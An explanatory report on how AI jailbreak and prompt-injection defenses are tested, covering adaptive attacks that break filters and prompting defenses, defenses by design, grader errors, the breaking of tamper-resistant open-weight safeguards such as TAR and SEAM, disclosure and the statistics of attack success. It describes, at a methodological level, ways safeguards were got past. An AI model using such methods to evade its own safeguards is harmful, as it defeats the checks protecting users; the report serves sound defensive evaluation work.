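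In the paper, fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the two prompting defenses, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model that its makers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. A comparison with the undefended model would have shown how little Spotlighting did, even without an adaptive attack.

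OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini is an even clearer case, because the fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defense, while the adaptive search broke the undefended model 75% of the time. A company could have added any of the seven defenses to it, run the fixed attack, and advertised an attack success rate of zero. Some of the defenses did help a little against the adaptive search. With Spotlighting, for example, the search succeeded 47% of the time. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these figures too.

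### People against automated search

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios, the contestants and the automated search attacked the same model with the same defense. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This compares a crowd with a single run of a search program, which might have done better if restarted several times. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The comparison also dates from 2025, and programs of this kind should improve as the language models they use improve. Still, a developer that had relied on the program alone would have missed a successful attack in nearly a third of the scenarios.

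The contest also shows that a crowd's attack success rate can be a poor measure of a defense. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The contestants didn't know whether a defense was present, and the filter is unlikely to have helped them. The rate was more likely higher with PromptGuard because different people took part or because the contestants had more practice by then.

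### Do weak filters still help?

Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are easy to install and can stop unskilled or opportunistic attackers. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, similarly found that several simple filters caught straightforward attacks but consistently missed long prompts that involve elaborate reasoning. A company can reasonably install such a filter to stop unskilled or opportunistic attackers, but it can't cite the filter's record against simple attacks as evidence that the filter would stop a skilled attacker.

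Filters also differ in how hard they are to beat. The classifiers Anthropic tested in its bounties took skilled people many hours to get past, whereas the search usually beat the filters in the table in a few dozen tries. A developer therefore can't infer the strength of its own filter from either set of results.

### Is unlimited effort too strict a standard?

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken and did not try to measure how hard this was. They argue that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of rented computers can break it in a day. Athalye and colleagues made a similar point in 2018, when they objected to tests that cap the attacker's computing power. They argued that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is not meaningfully stronger than one that takes one second.

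A developer might answer that few attackers will rent a computing cluster, and that attackers won't see what the testers saw. In the tests of filters, for example, the search received the filter's confidence score after every try. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that such attacks are a valuable worst-case test but criticize them as hard to repeat, because people often helped to produce them. They built a cheaper attacker that isn't told which defense it faces and receives only how often each hidden instruction worked. Over six rounds, a language model analyzes these results, proposes explanations for the failures, and writes a new version of the instruction.

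That was enough to make attacks succeed much more often. On an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the adaptive ones succeeded. For a filter called DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for a different group of defenses on a small open model. The success rate of the strongest attack against each defense averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. AutoDojo also weakens Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since a language model now does some of the diagnosis that used to require a researcher.

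The objection is sound in principle, but these defenses also failed against modest effort. A developer may limit the attacker's effort if the limit is part of its claim and fits its threat model, but the limit has to cover repeated attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent under adaptive attack. An attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred.

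### Defenses by design

All twelve defenses are meant to make a model recognize or ignore malicious text. *Defenses by design* instead limit what a model can do when it is fooled, on the assumption that this will sometimes happen. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defenses that last tend to use properties an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. Rewording an instruction on a web page doesn't turn it into a message from the user.

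The best-known example is CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't take actions. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks that origin against fixed rules before every action. If the bakery's owner asks for the price of flour, the plan doesn't include a purchase, so the agent won't buy anything, whatever the dishonest merchant hides on his page.

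Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or similar systems because most of their attacks would have been bound to fail. They add that such defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Five of the researchers had helped design CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the same model without it, and used almost three times as much text. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of the ten defenses they tested, but on four of five models it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most.

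A defense by design has the most trouble with tasks in which the agent is supposed to act on what it reads. Suppose the owner tells her agent to order whatever the merchant's newsletter recommends. The merchant doesn't need to disguise his instruction, because the owner has asked the agent to follow it. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user had spelled out the whole task, and 54% of the time when the user left the choice of action to be determined by outside text. For three of the four defenses by design in their study, the rate never exceeded 11% for any kind of task, partly because these systems often restrict the agent to reading when the request is that vague, which keeps it safe but prevents it from doing the job. Some systems ask the user to approve each risky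 action, but users who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

CaMeL also doesn't stop an injection from making the agent write a misleading summary, and its designers showed that an attacker can sometimes infer private information from the system's behavior. Rules that restrict an agent's actions don't help against a jailbreak where the answer itself is harmful.

Exact software checks can protect text if the developer knows precisely what has to stay secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an automated attacker that kept adapting for hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for the bakery, which has ten known recipes to protect, but nobody can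 list every dangerous answer about chemistry.

Defenses by design have had fewer adaptive tests than filters, and most of their published results still come from fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. With a small open model, fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weak point, a language model that updates the permissions. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

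This evidence is weaker than it looks. An attacker who knows the defense can always fall back on the fixed attack, so a competent adaptive attacker should do at least as well. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their disguise probably made the hidden instruction less persuasive to the agent, and that the low rate may reflect a weak attack. They also work for a company that builds its products on this type of defense. Ma and colleagues' attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o mini, compared with 52.4% with no defense. Defenses by design therefore look considerably stronger for agents, but so far people have put far less effort into breaking them than into breaking the twelve defenses.

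### The minimum test before going public

A public contest is adaptive to some extent, since contestants change their approach when something fails. But they start without knowing the design and may spend most of a short contest working it out. A developer can find the worst weaknesses sooner and more cheaply if it first does the following in private:

1. Finish the defense, record its version, and write a complete description of how it works. An adaptive attack starts from the finished design, so any later change calls for another round of attacks.
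2. Run a static test set with the defense on and off. If the attacks also fail with the defense off, they can't show whether it works, and the testers need stronger ones.
3. Give the description, the code and any filter scores to skilled people who didn't build the defense, and pay them for breaks. The designers should spend some days attacking it too, because they often know best where it is weak.
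4. Attack each part of the defense separately. In a complicated system, one or two parts often decide whether the whole thing fails.
5. Use both people and an automated search, and let both see the response and try again. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model does this, and when they counted only its first message, it succeeded at most 1% of the time.
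6. Keep going until more attempts stop producing more breaks. Nasr and colleagues' search usually leveled off after 100 to 200 tries, so a limit of ten would have hidden much of what it found.
7. When an attack fails, find out why and change it, as Carlini and Wagner did with the randomized detector.
8. For each harmful task, report the best result of any attack, together with the effort it took and the over-refusal rate. An average over many weak attacks can hide one that always works.

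If this testing reveals an easy break, the developer should repair the defense before announcing a prize. Otherwise, the developer can publish the test record with the contest rules, leaving out the attack texts, so that outsiders know what the defense had already withstood.

### Signs that a developer skipped it

The most common warning sign is that a developer announces a near-zero attack success rate on a well-known public test set and mentions no other attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with such results were often among the easiest to break. Other warning signs are that the developer gives no success rate for the undefended model, or that it tested an older version than the one it is selling.

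Some developers report an "adaptive" attack that they took unchanged from a paper about a different defense or stopped after a few dozen steps. If the results show that the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, or that attackers who knew the design did worse than those who didn't, the attack probably wasn't working properly. A developer that won't describe its defense even to vetted testers may be relying more on secrecy than on the defense itself.

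A report can avoid all these faults and still rely on a weak attack, as happened with most of the thirteen defenses in 2020. The best evidence of serious effort is an account of the attacks that failed and what the testers changed after each one.

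## Grading attempts and making the result repeatable

An attack success rate depends on who grades the attempts and what they count as a success. Suppose a cousin gets the bakery's chatbot to name the ingredients of the cinnamon buns without the quantities. Two honest graders could disagree about whether that counts as a success, and over thousands of attempts, such disagreements can change the measured rate more than a safeguard does.

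*AgentDrift* (2026) cites a test of web agents, WASP, in which attackers diverted agents from their task in 17% to 86% of cases, but the agents completed the attacker's whole goal in at most 16%. A developer could truthfully publish either figure. In Gray Swan's injection contest, according to Dziemian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but it both took the action and met the concealment rule in only 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were about 2% and 0.5%. Gemini's rate was therefore about eight times Opus's without the concealment rule and seventeen times with it. The grader in *LivePI* (2026) avoids this choice by giving two verdicts, one on whether the agent followed the hidden instructions at all and one on whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

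### Programs, models and people as graders

The simplest grader is a program that checks what the agent did, for example by searching the bakery's order log for a doubled flour order. It is cheap to run and treats every contestant alike, but it can be too literal. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a game in which attackers try to make a model say "access granted". The program rejected one answer with a typo and another that gave the phrase in hexadecimal code. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of five test sets for prompt injection rely mainly on such exact checks, which miss real successes and so understate the attack success rate. These errors may go unnoticed because the program's results are consistent, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that a fixed rule can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Grading faults are also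 common in tests of what agents can do. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten widely used benchmarks and found faults that distorted results by up to 100% in relative terms.

Conventional programs can't judge whether a page of chemistry is dangerous, so most jailbreak tests use an AI model as the grader. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four such graders on 596 answers that people had already labeled, about 45% of them as harmful. One grader was a classifier trained for this purpose, and the others were small general-purpose models given short instructions. Gao's error figures imply that the classifier would have rated 53% of the answers harmful, and the general-purpose models 36%, 8% and 3%. Larger models with better instructions would probably do better, but readers can't tell how far off a study's reported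 rate might be unless they know which grader it used.

The general models were also easy to fool. When Gao put a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer that these models had caught, the models changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases. The classifier almost never did. But when Gao used the classifier's internal parameters to compute a string of characters to add to the answer, the classifier changed its verdict in 21 of 30 cases.

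Human experts can recognize a disguised answer and tell whether the instructions would work, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. Two people checked 80 of the answers that had fooled Gao's graders and disagreed about five. In two of those cases, the refusal at the beginning had misled one of them too. Human graders also need a definition of a harmful answer. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, told their labelers to count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail. That is reasonable for testing whether a model refuses, but it would overstate how much help a weapon-maker got.

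Many organizers therefore combine methods. In most of Gray Swan's scenarios, a program checked the action and a model scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10, with 7 as the threshold. Dziemian and colleagues chose the threshold based on experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data. Nasr and colleagues used automated graders to guide their search but checked every success by hand.

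The hand check matters because an attack that uses a grader's score to improve itself will also find the grader's mistakes, and an attack that makes thousands of attempts will find them by luck. In one of Schwinn and colleagues' comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which tried many slightly altered prompts, had the lowest rate after they corrected for false alarms.

### Judging the same attempts again

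*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) shows how much a second judgment can change a result. It reports on automated attacks against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, based on 7,826 harmful requests. A fast grader scored the answers during the attacks. Three other models then judged each apparent success again, and Franco counted it if two of them agreed.

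One of the three judges confirmed 99% to 100% of the attempts it graded, so an attempt needed only one more vote to be confirmed. In a revised version, Franco used five judges from five companies and required four to agree. The table shows the success rates for three kinds of attack. In tree search, an attacking model tries several versions of a prompt and develops the best. In repeated rewriting, it revises a prompt after each refusal. In persuasion, it rewords the request once.

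| Attack | Target | First grader alone | Two of three judges | Four of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Opus 4.8 | 16% | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| Tree search | Fable 5 | 8% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Repeated rewriting | Opus 4.8 | 49% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | Fable 5 | 16% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Persuasion | Opus 4.8 | 5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Persuasion | Fable 5 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The first grader's figures are calculated from the share of its verdicts that the five judges confirmed. Without the second judgment, Franco would have reported that repeated rewriting succeeded against Opus 4.8 about half the time and was the best attack on both models. After the second judgment, tree search was slightly ahead. The tests of repeated rewriting covered only a subset of the requests, which differed between the models. One rate rose after the second judgment, so the five judges weren't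 simply stricter than the first grader.

Franco kept every judge's vote, so readers can try other voting rules. The revision added a newer model, Fable 5.1. If one vote in five is enough, the combined success rate of tree search and persuasion is 10.4% for Opus 4.8 and 9.9% for Fable 5.1. If all five judges must agree, the rates are 1.4% and 4.1%, so which model looks weaker depends on the voting rule. Fable 5 does best under every rule. Requiring unanimity also gives a veto to the strictest judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It confirmed 20% of the apparent successes, while each of the others confirmed 58% or more.

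The judges saw only what the first grader had flagged, so they could remove false alarms but not find successes it had missed. They can also make the same mistakes as each other, as Schwinn and colleagues found with their own graders, which agreed almost unanimously on some types of request and were consistently wrong. Humans have not checked Franco's results on a large scale. In a small sample of confirmed answers, about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the harmful material, so a human checker has to read each answer to the end.

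An organizer can estimate the grader's errors by having people grade a random sample of all attempts, including those the grader rejected. The sample gives estimates of the grader's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and its *recall*, the share of harmful answers that it flags. Multiplying the reported rate by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the missed successes. For Gao's classifier, 53% × 0.835 ÷ 0.974 gives about 45%, the rate human graders found.

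The correction is safe only if the sample resembles the test. The same classifier graded about 90% of Gao's answers correctly, but in Schwinn and colleagues' study its accuracy fell as low as 45% on one model's answers. Their sample was unusually hard because it contained only answers that another grader had already flagged. A published success rate depends most on such answers, and the "coin flip" in the study's title describes grading them, not grading in general.

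### An attack that works three times in ten

Even with a perfect grader, the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose a cousin tells the bedtime story in ten fresh chats and gets the bun recipe in three. That refutes the claim that nobody can get it. But if the true rate is 30%, a skeptic who tries the story once has a 70% chance of failing, and one who tries three times has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing every time. Neither failure would be a good reason to reject her report.

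If a thief's story works in 30% of chats, the chance of at least one success in ten chats is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If the story works equally well for all ten recipes, a thief with one try per recipe has about one chance in 170,000 of getting them all. With ten tries per recipe, the chance is 75%. The rules of a test should therefore specify how many tries each question allows.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) separates an attack's *strength*, its average score over several answers, from its *success*, the score of the best answer. The cousin should report both, along with the number of chats. Ten chats give only a rough estimate of the rate, and the calculation assumes that one chat doesn't affect the next.

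### What to record

Somebody who wants to repeat a test needs the following:

- **Model:** the exact version and the service that supplied it, since a product name may cover several versions.
- **Date:** the time of each attempt.
- **Settings:** how randomly the model chose its words, how long its answers could be, whether it could reason first, and which tools it had.
- **System prompt:** the developer's standing instructions to the model, in full, and the format in which the testers sent their questions.
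- **Safeguards:** every classifier and filter in force, its threshold, and what it did on each attempt.
- **Attempts:** complete conversations, including the failures.
- **Randomness:** the *seeds*, which are the starting numbers that make a program repeat its random choices, or else the result of every repeated run.
- **Grading:** the grader's version, instructions and threshold, and every verdict.

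The organizer does not have to publish all of this, but if it keeps only the successes, nobody can later calculate a success rate or check what the grader missed.

### When small changes reversed the result

Models with open weights should be the easiest to retest. In 2024, two research teams announced protections for these models that were meant to survive harmful retraining. RepNoise is designed to scramble the model's internal representation of harmful material. TAR's training simulates retraining attacks while the protection is being built. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes TAR as the first method to hold up under the rigorous red teaming it considered.

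In December of that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues attacked the released files again (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). RepNoise's designers had always fed the harmful training examples to the model in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times. At two of the settings, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. The original result was within the range of the new ones, so RepNoise's designers had reported it accurately, but it came from a single run.

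TAR was designed to keep a model from relearning facts about biological weapons. The test used multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. TAR's designers had reported that two of three retraining attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best score for each was above 60%, close to the original model's score. Other small changes also affected the results.

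| Change to the test | Result |
|---|---|
| A standard training program instead of the designers' own | Attacks on both protections succeeded more reliably |
| A gentler start to the retraining | An attack on TAR that had sometimes failed now worked consistently |
| The same questions in the model's usual chat format | TAR's first version scored over 45% without any retraining |

Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the first steps of retraining changed the model so much that they damaged it. Starting with smaller changes avoided this.

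TAR's second version no longer failed when the questions came in chat format. But it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense, and it scored 5% on school math problems, compared with 74% for the unprotected model. It would have looked like an improvement on a test that measured only dangerous knowledge.

Qi and colleagues accept that such protections may still make attacks harder. They recommend narrower claims, like a safe rating that certifies that the safe can resist an expert with specified tools for 15 minutes.

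In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) found further weaknesses that can be exploited without retraining the model. They tested a version of TAR meant to preserve refusals and a newer method, SEAM, which is meant to ruin a model if someone retrains it for harm. Their main attack removes the part of the model's internal signal that leads it to refuse. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the success rate from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR.

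These rates count a request as broken if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the attack still succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, barely above the rate with no attack. Kuo and colleagues trained both protections themselves, so their result doesn't directly test the files the original designers released.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that retraining is only one of the attacks a tester should try. Testing tools have also improved. *TamperTest* measures a model throughout retraining, not just before and after. The attacks in published tests may still be weak. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 retraining steps in one later study cost about $200. Its author knows of no rigorous study of how the cost of an attack grows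 with model size.

### Why hosted models are hard to retest

A tester can't keep a copy of a model that a company hosts. Schwinn and colleagues left such models out of their study partly because companies often change or withdraw them without notice. If an attempt to repeat a result fails, the original report might have been wrong, or the developer might have fixed the weakness or changed something unrelated.

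The tester may not know which model answered. In June 2026, several organizations reported that they could not fully test Claude Fable 5. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt went to the weaker Opus 4.8. The coding app recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Programs that connected directly to the model got a refusal, unless the tester had chosen to send refused prompts to Opus 4.8.

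The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, which differed in how they treated refusals. Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, second among the models tested, when Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 56% and came 94th. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation wanted to keep its questions secret.

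These were tests of ability, but rerouting can mislead a safety test in the same way. A harmful answer under Fable 5's name might have come from Opus 4.8, and a failed attack might never have reached Fable 5. In Franco's study, 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts on Fable 5 got an empty reply, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded about equally often, 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Fable 5's apparent advantage in that test therefore came mostly from not answering. Franco attributes the empty replies to the model, but classifiers may have blocked some of the prompts. Either kind of refusal may protect a customer well enough, but a researcher who wants to know what made the model safer needs to distinguish between them.

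Access can also end during a test. The security group 0DIN was still testing Fable 5 when Anthropic suspended the model that month, amid a dispute over a jailbreak. The group therefore describes the eleven working jailbreaks it counted in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* as a minimum.

A developer can solve most of these problems by keeping the tested version, with the same safeguards, available to selected outsiders for a fixed period, and by stating in every reply which model produced it and whether a classifier intervened. If keeping the old version running would be unsafe, a government institute could repeat the main attacks before the developer withdraws it.

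### Publishing attacks without helping attackers

Publishing the prompt is the easiest way to let others confirm a jailbreak, but it also gives the prompt to people who want to misuse it. Nasr and colleagues published examples of their attacks and argued that secrecy would be more dangerous, because developers would keep relying on defenses that only appear to work. This argument is convincing for prompts that make a test agent delete an imaginary file, but weaker for a method that gets weapons instructions from a model millions of people can use.

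| Approach | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can repeat the attack and the grading | Criminals can use the attack immediately |
| Test kit without attack text | Anyone can inspect the scenarios and grading, and try their own attacks | Nobody can confirm the original successes |
| Sharing with government institutes | Experts with secure facilities can repeat everything | The public must trust the institutes, which may not publish their findings |
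| Delayed disclosure | Anyone can repeat the attack later, if the old version is still available | The developer may be slow to fix the weakness, or unable to |

Organizers can combine these approaches. Gray Swan publishes a kit, shares its data with government institutes, and offers to test other people's models against its collection of 2,679 successful attacks. A developer can then learn how its model does without seeing the attacks, but it has to trust Gray Swan to run them properly.

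An organizer that delays disclosure should also warn other companies whose models the attack might break, and set a publication date in advance. Without a date, a developer could postpone disclosure indefinitely. The organizer can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the attack file on the day of the test. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the attack, but once the file is published, anyone can use the fingerprint to verify that the file hasn't changed since the test.

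### Legal protection for outside testers

A tester who follows the rules of a contest has the organizer's permission. Outside such programs, permission is less certain as of 2026. Many companies' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a company can close an account without going to court. Schwinn and colleagues report that companies often suspended accounts that sent them harmful text to grade. These suspensions can bias a study because the test stops early on the most dangerous questions.

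In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. Copyright law also restricts breaking technical protections, with an exception for some security research. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a separate exception for research on bias and other harmful behavior in AI models. It reviews such exceptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

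Testers therefore still depend heavily on what developers promise them. A useful promise is made in writing, names the systems testers may attack, and commits the company not to sue them or close their accounts if they follow the rules. It should also cover publication, so that no winner gets a letter like the one SDMI's lawyer sent. But the promise binds only the company that makes it, so a tester whose attack reaches another firm's server or a stranger's data may have no protection.

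## Calculating what a result supports

After grading the attempts, an organizer knows how many succeeded. Readers usually want to know more, such as how likely the next attacker is to succeed or whether this year's system is better than last year's. Calculating these answers from the graded results takes little arithmetic, but it depends on assumptions that public tests often violate.

### When nobody succeeds

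Suppose the cousins make 100 attempts on the bakery's chatbot and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be 3%. At that rate, each attempt fails with probability 0.97, so all 100 fail with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher rate, 100 failures would be even less likely, so statisticians call 3% the 95% upper limit.

After n independent attempts without a success, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n. This *rule of three* comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the success rate p, and the 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20. The rule gives a slightly high limit for small tests. After ten failures, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

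Few jailbreak tests come as close to independent attempts as the random search that FAR.AI ran in July 2026 for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI collected 67 widely available jailbreak techniques, such as role play and encodings, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random and tried them on several models. None was a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all combinations might still be universal jailbreaks, or 300,000 out of 100 million.

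The rule also applies to parts of a large contest. In Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the scenarios. If attackers spread their attempts evenly, each of these scenarios received about 320 attempts, which gives an upper limit of 0.9% on the attack success rate. That is higher than Opus's overall rate of 0.5%, so Opus could be more vulnerable than average in any one of them. It can't be more vulnerable than average in all of them, because together they received nearly 7,800 attempts, which limits their average rate to 0.04%.

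### Counting people instead of messages

Those last figures are correct only if each message is an independent test, and people don't attack that way. A cousin who fails with one bedtime story usually tries another. If the chatbot is good at spotting bedtime stories, her next fifty stories will fail for the same reason, and the owner will learn little more from them than from the first.

Successes cluster too. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, became more frequent somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because attackers had found something that worked and reused it. Four of the five families of universal attacks in the contest each came from a single person. The researchers removed exact duplicates before counting but kept near-copies. They report that attacks on tool-using agents succeeded 4.82% of the time, with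 a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow is justified only if attempts are independent. The success rate for another crowd of the same size could easily fall outside it, depending on whether the crowd included a few very good attackers.

Suppose 20 skilled attackers send 500 messages each and nobody succeeds. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.03% per message but about 14% per attacker. If one skilled attacker in seven could break the system, there would still be roughly a 5% chance that none of these 20 could.

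The best figure for a single message lies between those you get by counting every attempt as independent and by counting each person once, depending on how alike one person's attempts are. Survey statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if attempts by the same person are no more alike than attempts by strangers, and 1 if each person's attempts all succeed or fail together. If each person makes m attempts, a total of n attempts is equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones.

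| Correlation ρ | Independent attempts that the 10,000 messages are worth | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | about 1,700 | 0.18% |
| 0.1 | about 200 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

At a correlation of 0.1, doubling each attacker's messages to 1,000 would raise the number of independent attempts from 196 to 198, while doubling the number of attackers would raise it to 393. Nobody can estimate ρ from a test in which every attempt failed, so the organizer of such a test should report the limit per person as well as the limit per message.

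The attackers also have to be skilled. FAR.AI asked one experienced attacker to choose 500 combinations of the same techniques it had combined at random. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 77% of his choices were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. On either model, random sampling would need, on average, more than ten times as many attempts to find as many universal jailbreaks as he did.

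Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 attackers who made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of those attempts succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But only 1,179 of the attackers, or 26%, ever succeeded. Many of the others may have sent just a few messages. Either way, a developer that advertised surviving "4,508 attackers" would be counting many people who posed little danger to any model.

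### From a success rate to a risk

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk, because attackers can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At Opus's 0.5% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
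|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra, the strongest model in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the injection contest) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2.8% (average in Gray Swan's totals) | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the weakest model in the November contest) | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These percentages are usually too high for repeated attacks on the same target. Anthropic reported that adaptive prompt injection against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt. If attempts were independent, that would imply a success rate of 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some tasks are easy to attack and others hard, and repeated attempts on the hard ones keep failing.

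For an attacker who already has a working method, the percentages are too low, as Gray Swan's reruns of successful attacks showed.

The expected number of successes doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. If 10,000 assistants each read one booby-trapped web page and the success rate is 0.5%, on average 50 will follow the page's instructions. Correlation between attempts affects how the damage is distributed. There might be no successful attacks for a month, and then a single reusable attack might succeed against hundreds of assistants.

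### Hours without a break

Bounty programs often report hours of work rather than attempts. The simplest way to handle hours is to assume that breaks occur at a steady average rate of r per hour. The chance of no breaks in t hours is then e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718.

Anthropic's 2025 demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000/3,700), or 44%. The 2024 prototype bounty found none in a little over 3,000 hours, so its clean record does not indicate that the prototype was stronger than the system jailbroken in the demo. A developer that runs a 1,000-hour bounty, roughly the size of Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5, has a 76% chance of a clean result even if its system is no better than the 2025 one.

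The answer changes with the definition of a break.

| What counts as a break in the demo | Breaks in 3,700 hours | Chance of none in 1,000 hours | Chance of none in 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak | 1 | 76% | 44% |
| A universal or borderline jailbreak | 2 | 58% | 20% |
| Answers to all eight questions by any method | 4 | 34% | 4% |

A rate based on one event is also extremely uncertain. The standard 95% interval runs from one universal jailbreak in about 660 hours to one in about 146,000. The chance that a 1,000-hour bounty would produce no universal jailbreak is 22% at the first rate and 99% at the second.

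The two tests can be compared without estimating the rate. Suppose the 2025 system and a newer one are equally hard to break, and one universal jailbreak turns up in 4,700 hours of work on the two together. The chance that it turns up in the 3,700 hours spent on the older system is 3,700/4,700, or 79%. A result this likely when nothing has changed can't show improvement. To lower that chance to 5%, the newer system would have to go about 70,000 hours without a universal jailbreak.

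More frequent events are much more useful. Four people answered all eight questions, all in the older test. If the two systems were equally strong, the chance of that would be (3,700/4,700)⁴, or 38%. About 4,100 hours of the newer test with nobody answering all eight would reduce that chance to 5%. A developer that wants to show progress should therefore compare partial breaks, which happen often enough to count, and report universal jailbreaks separately.

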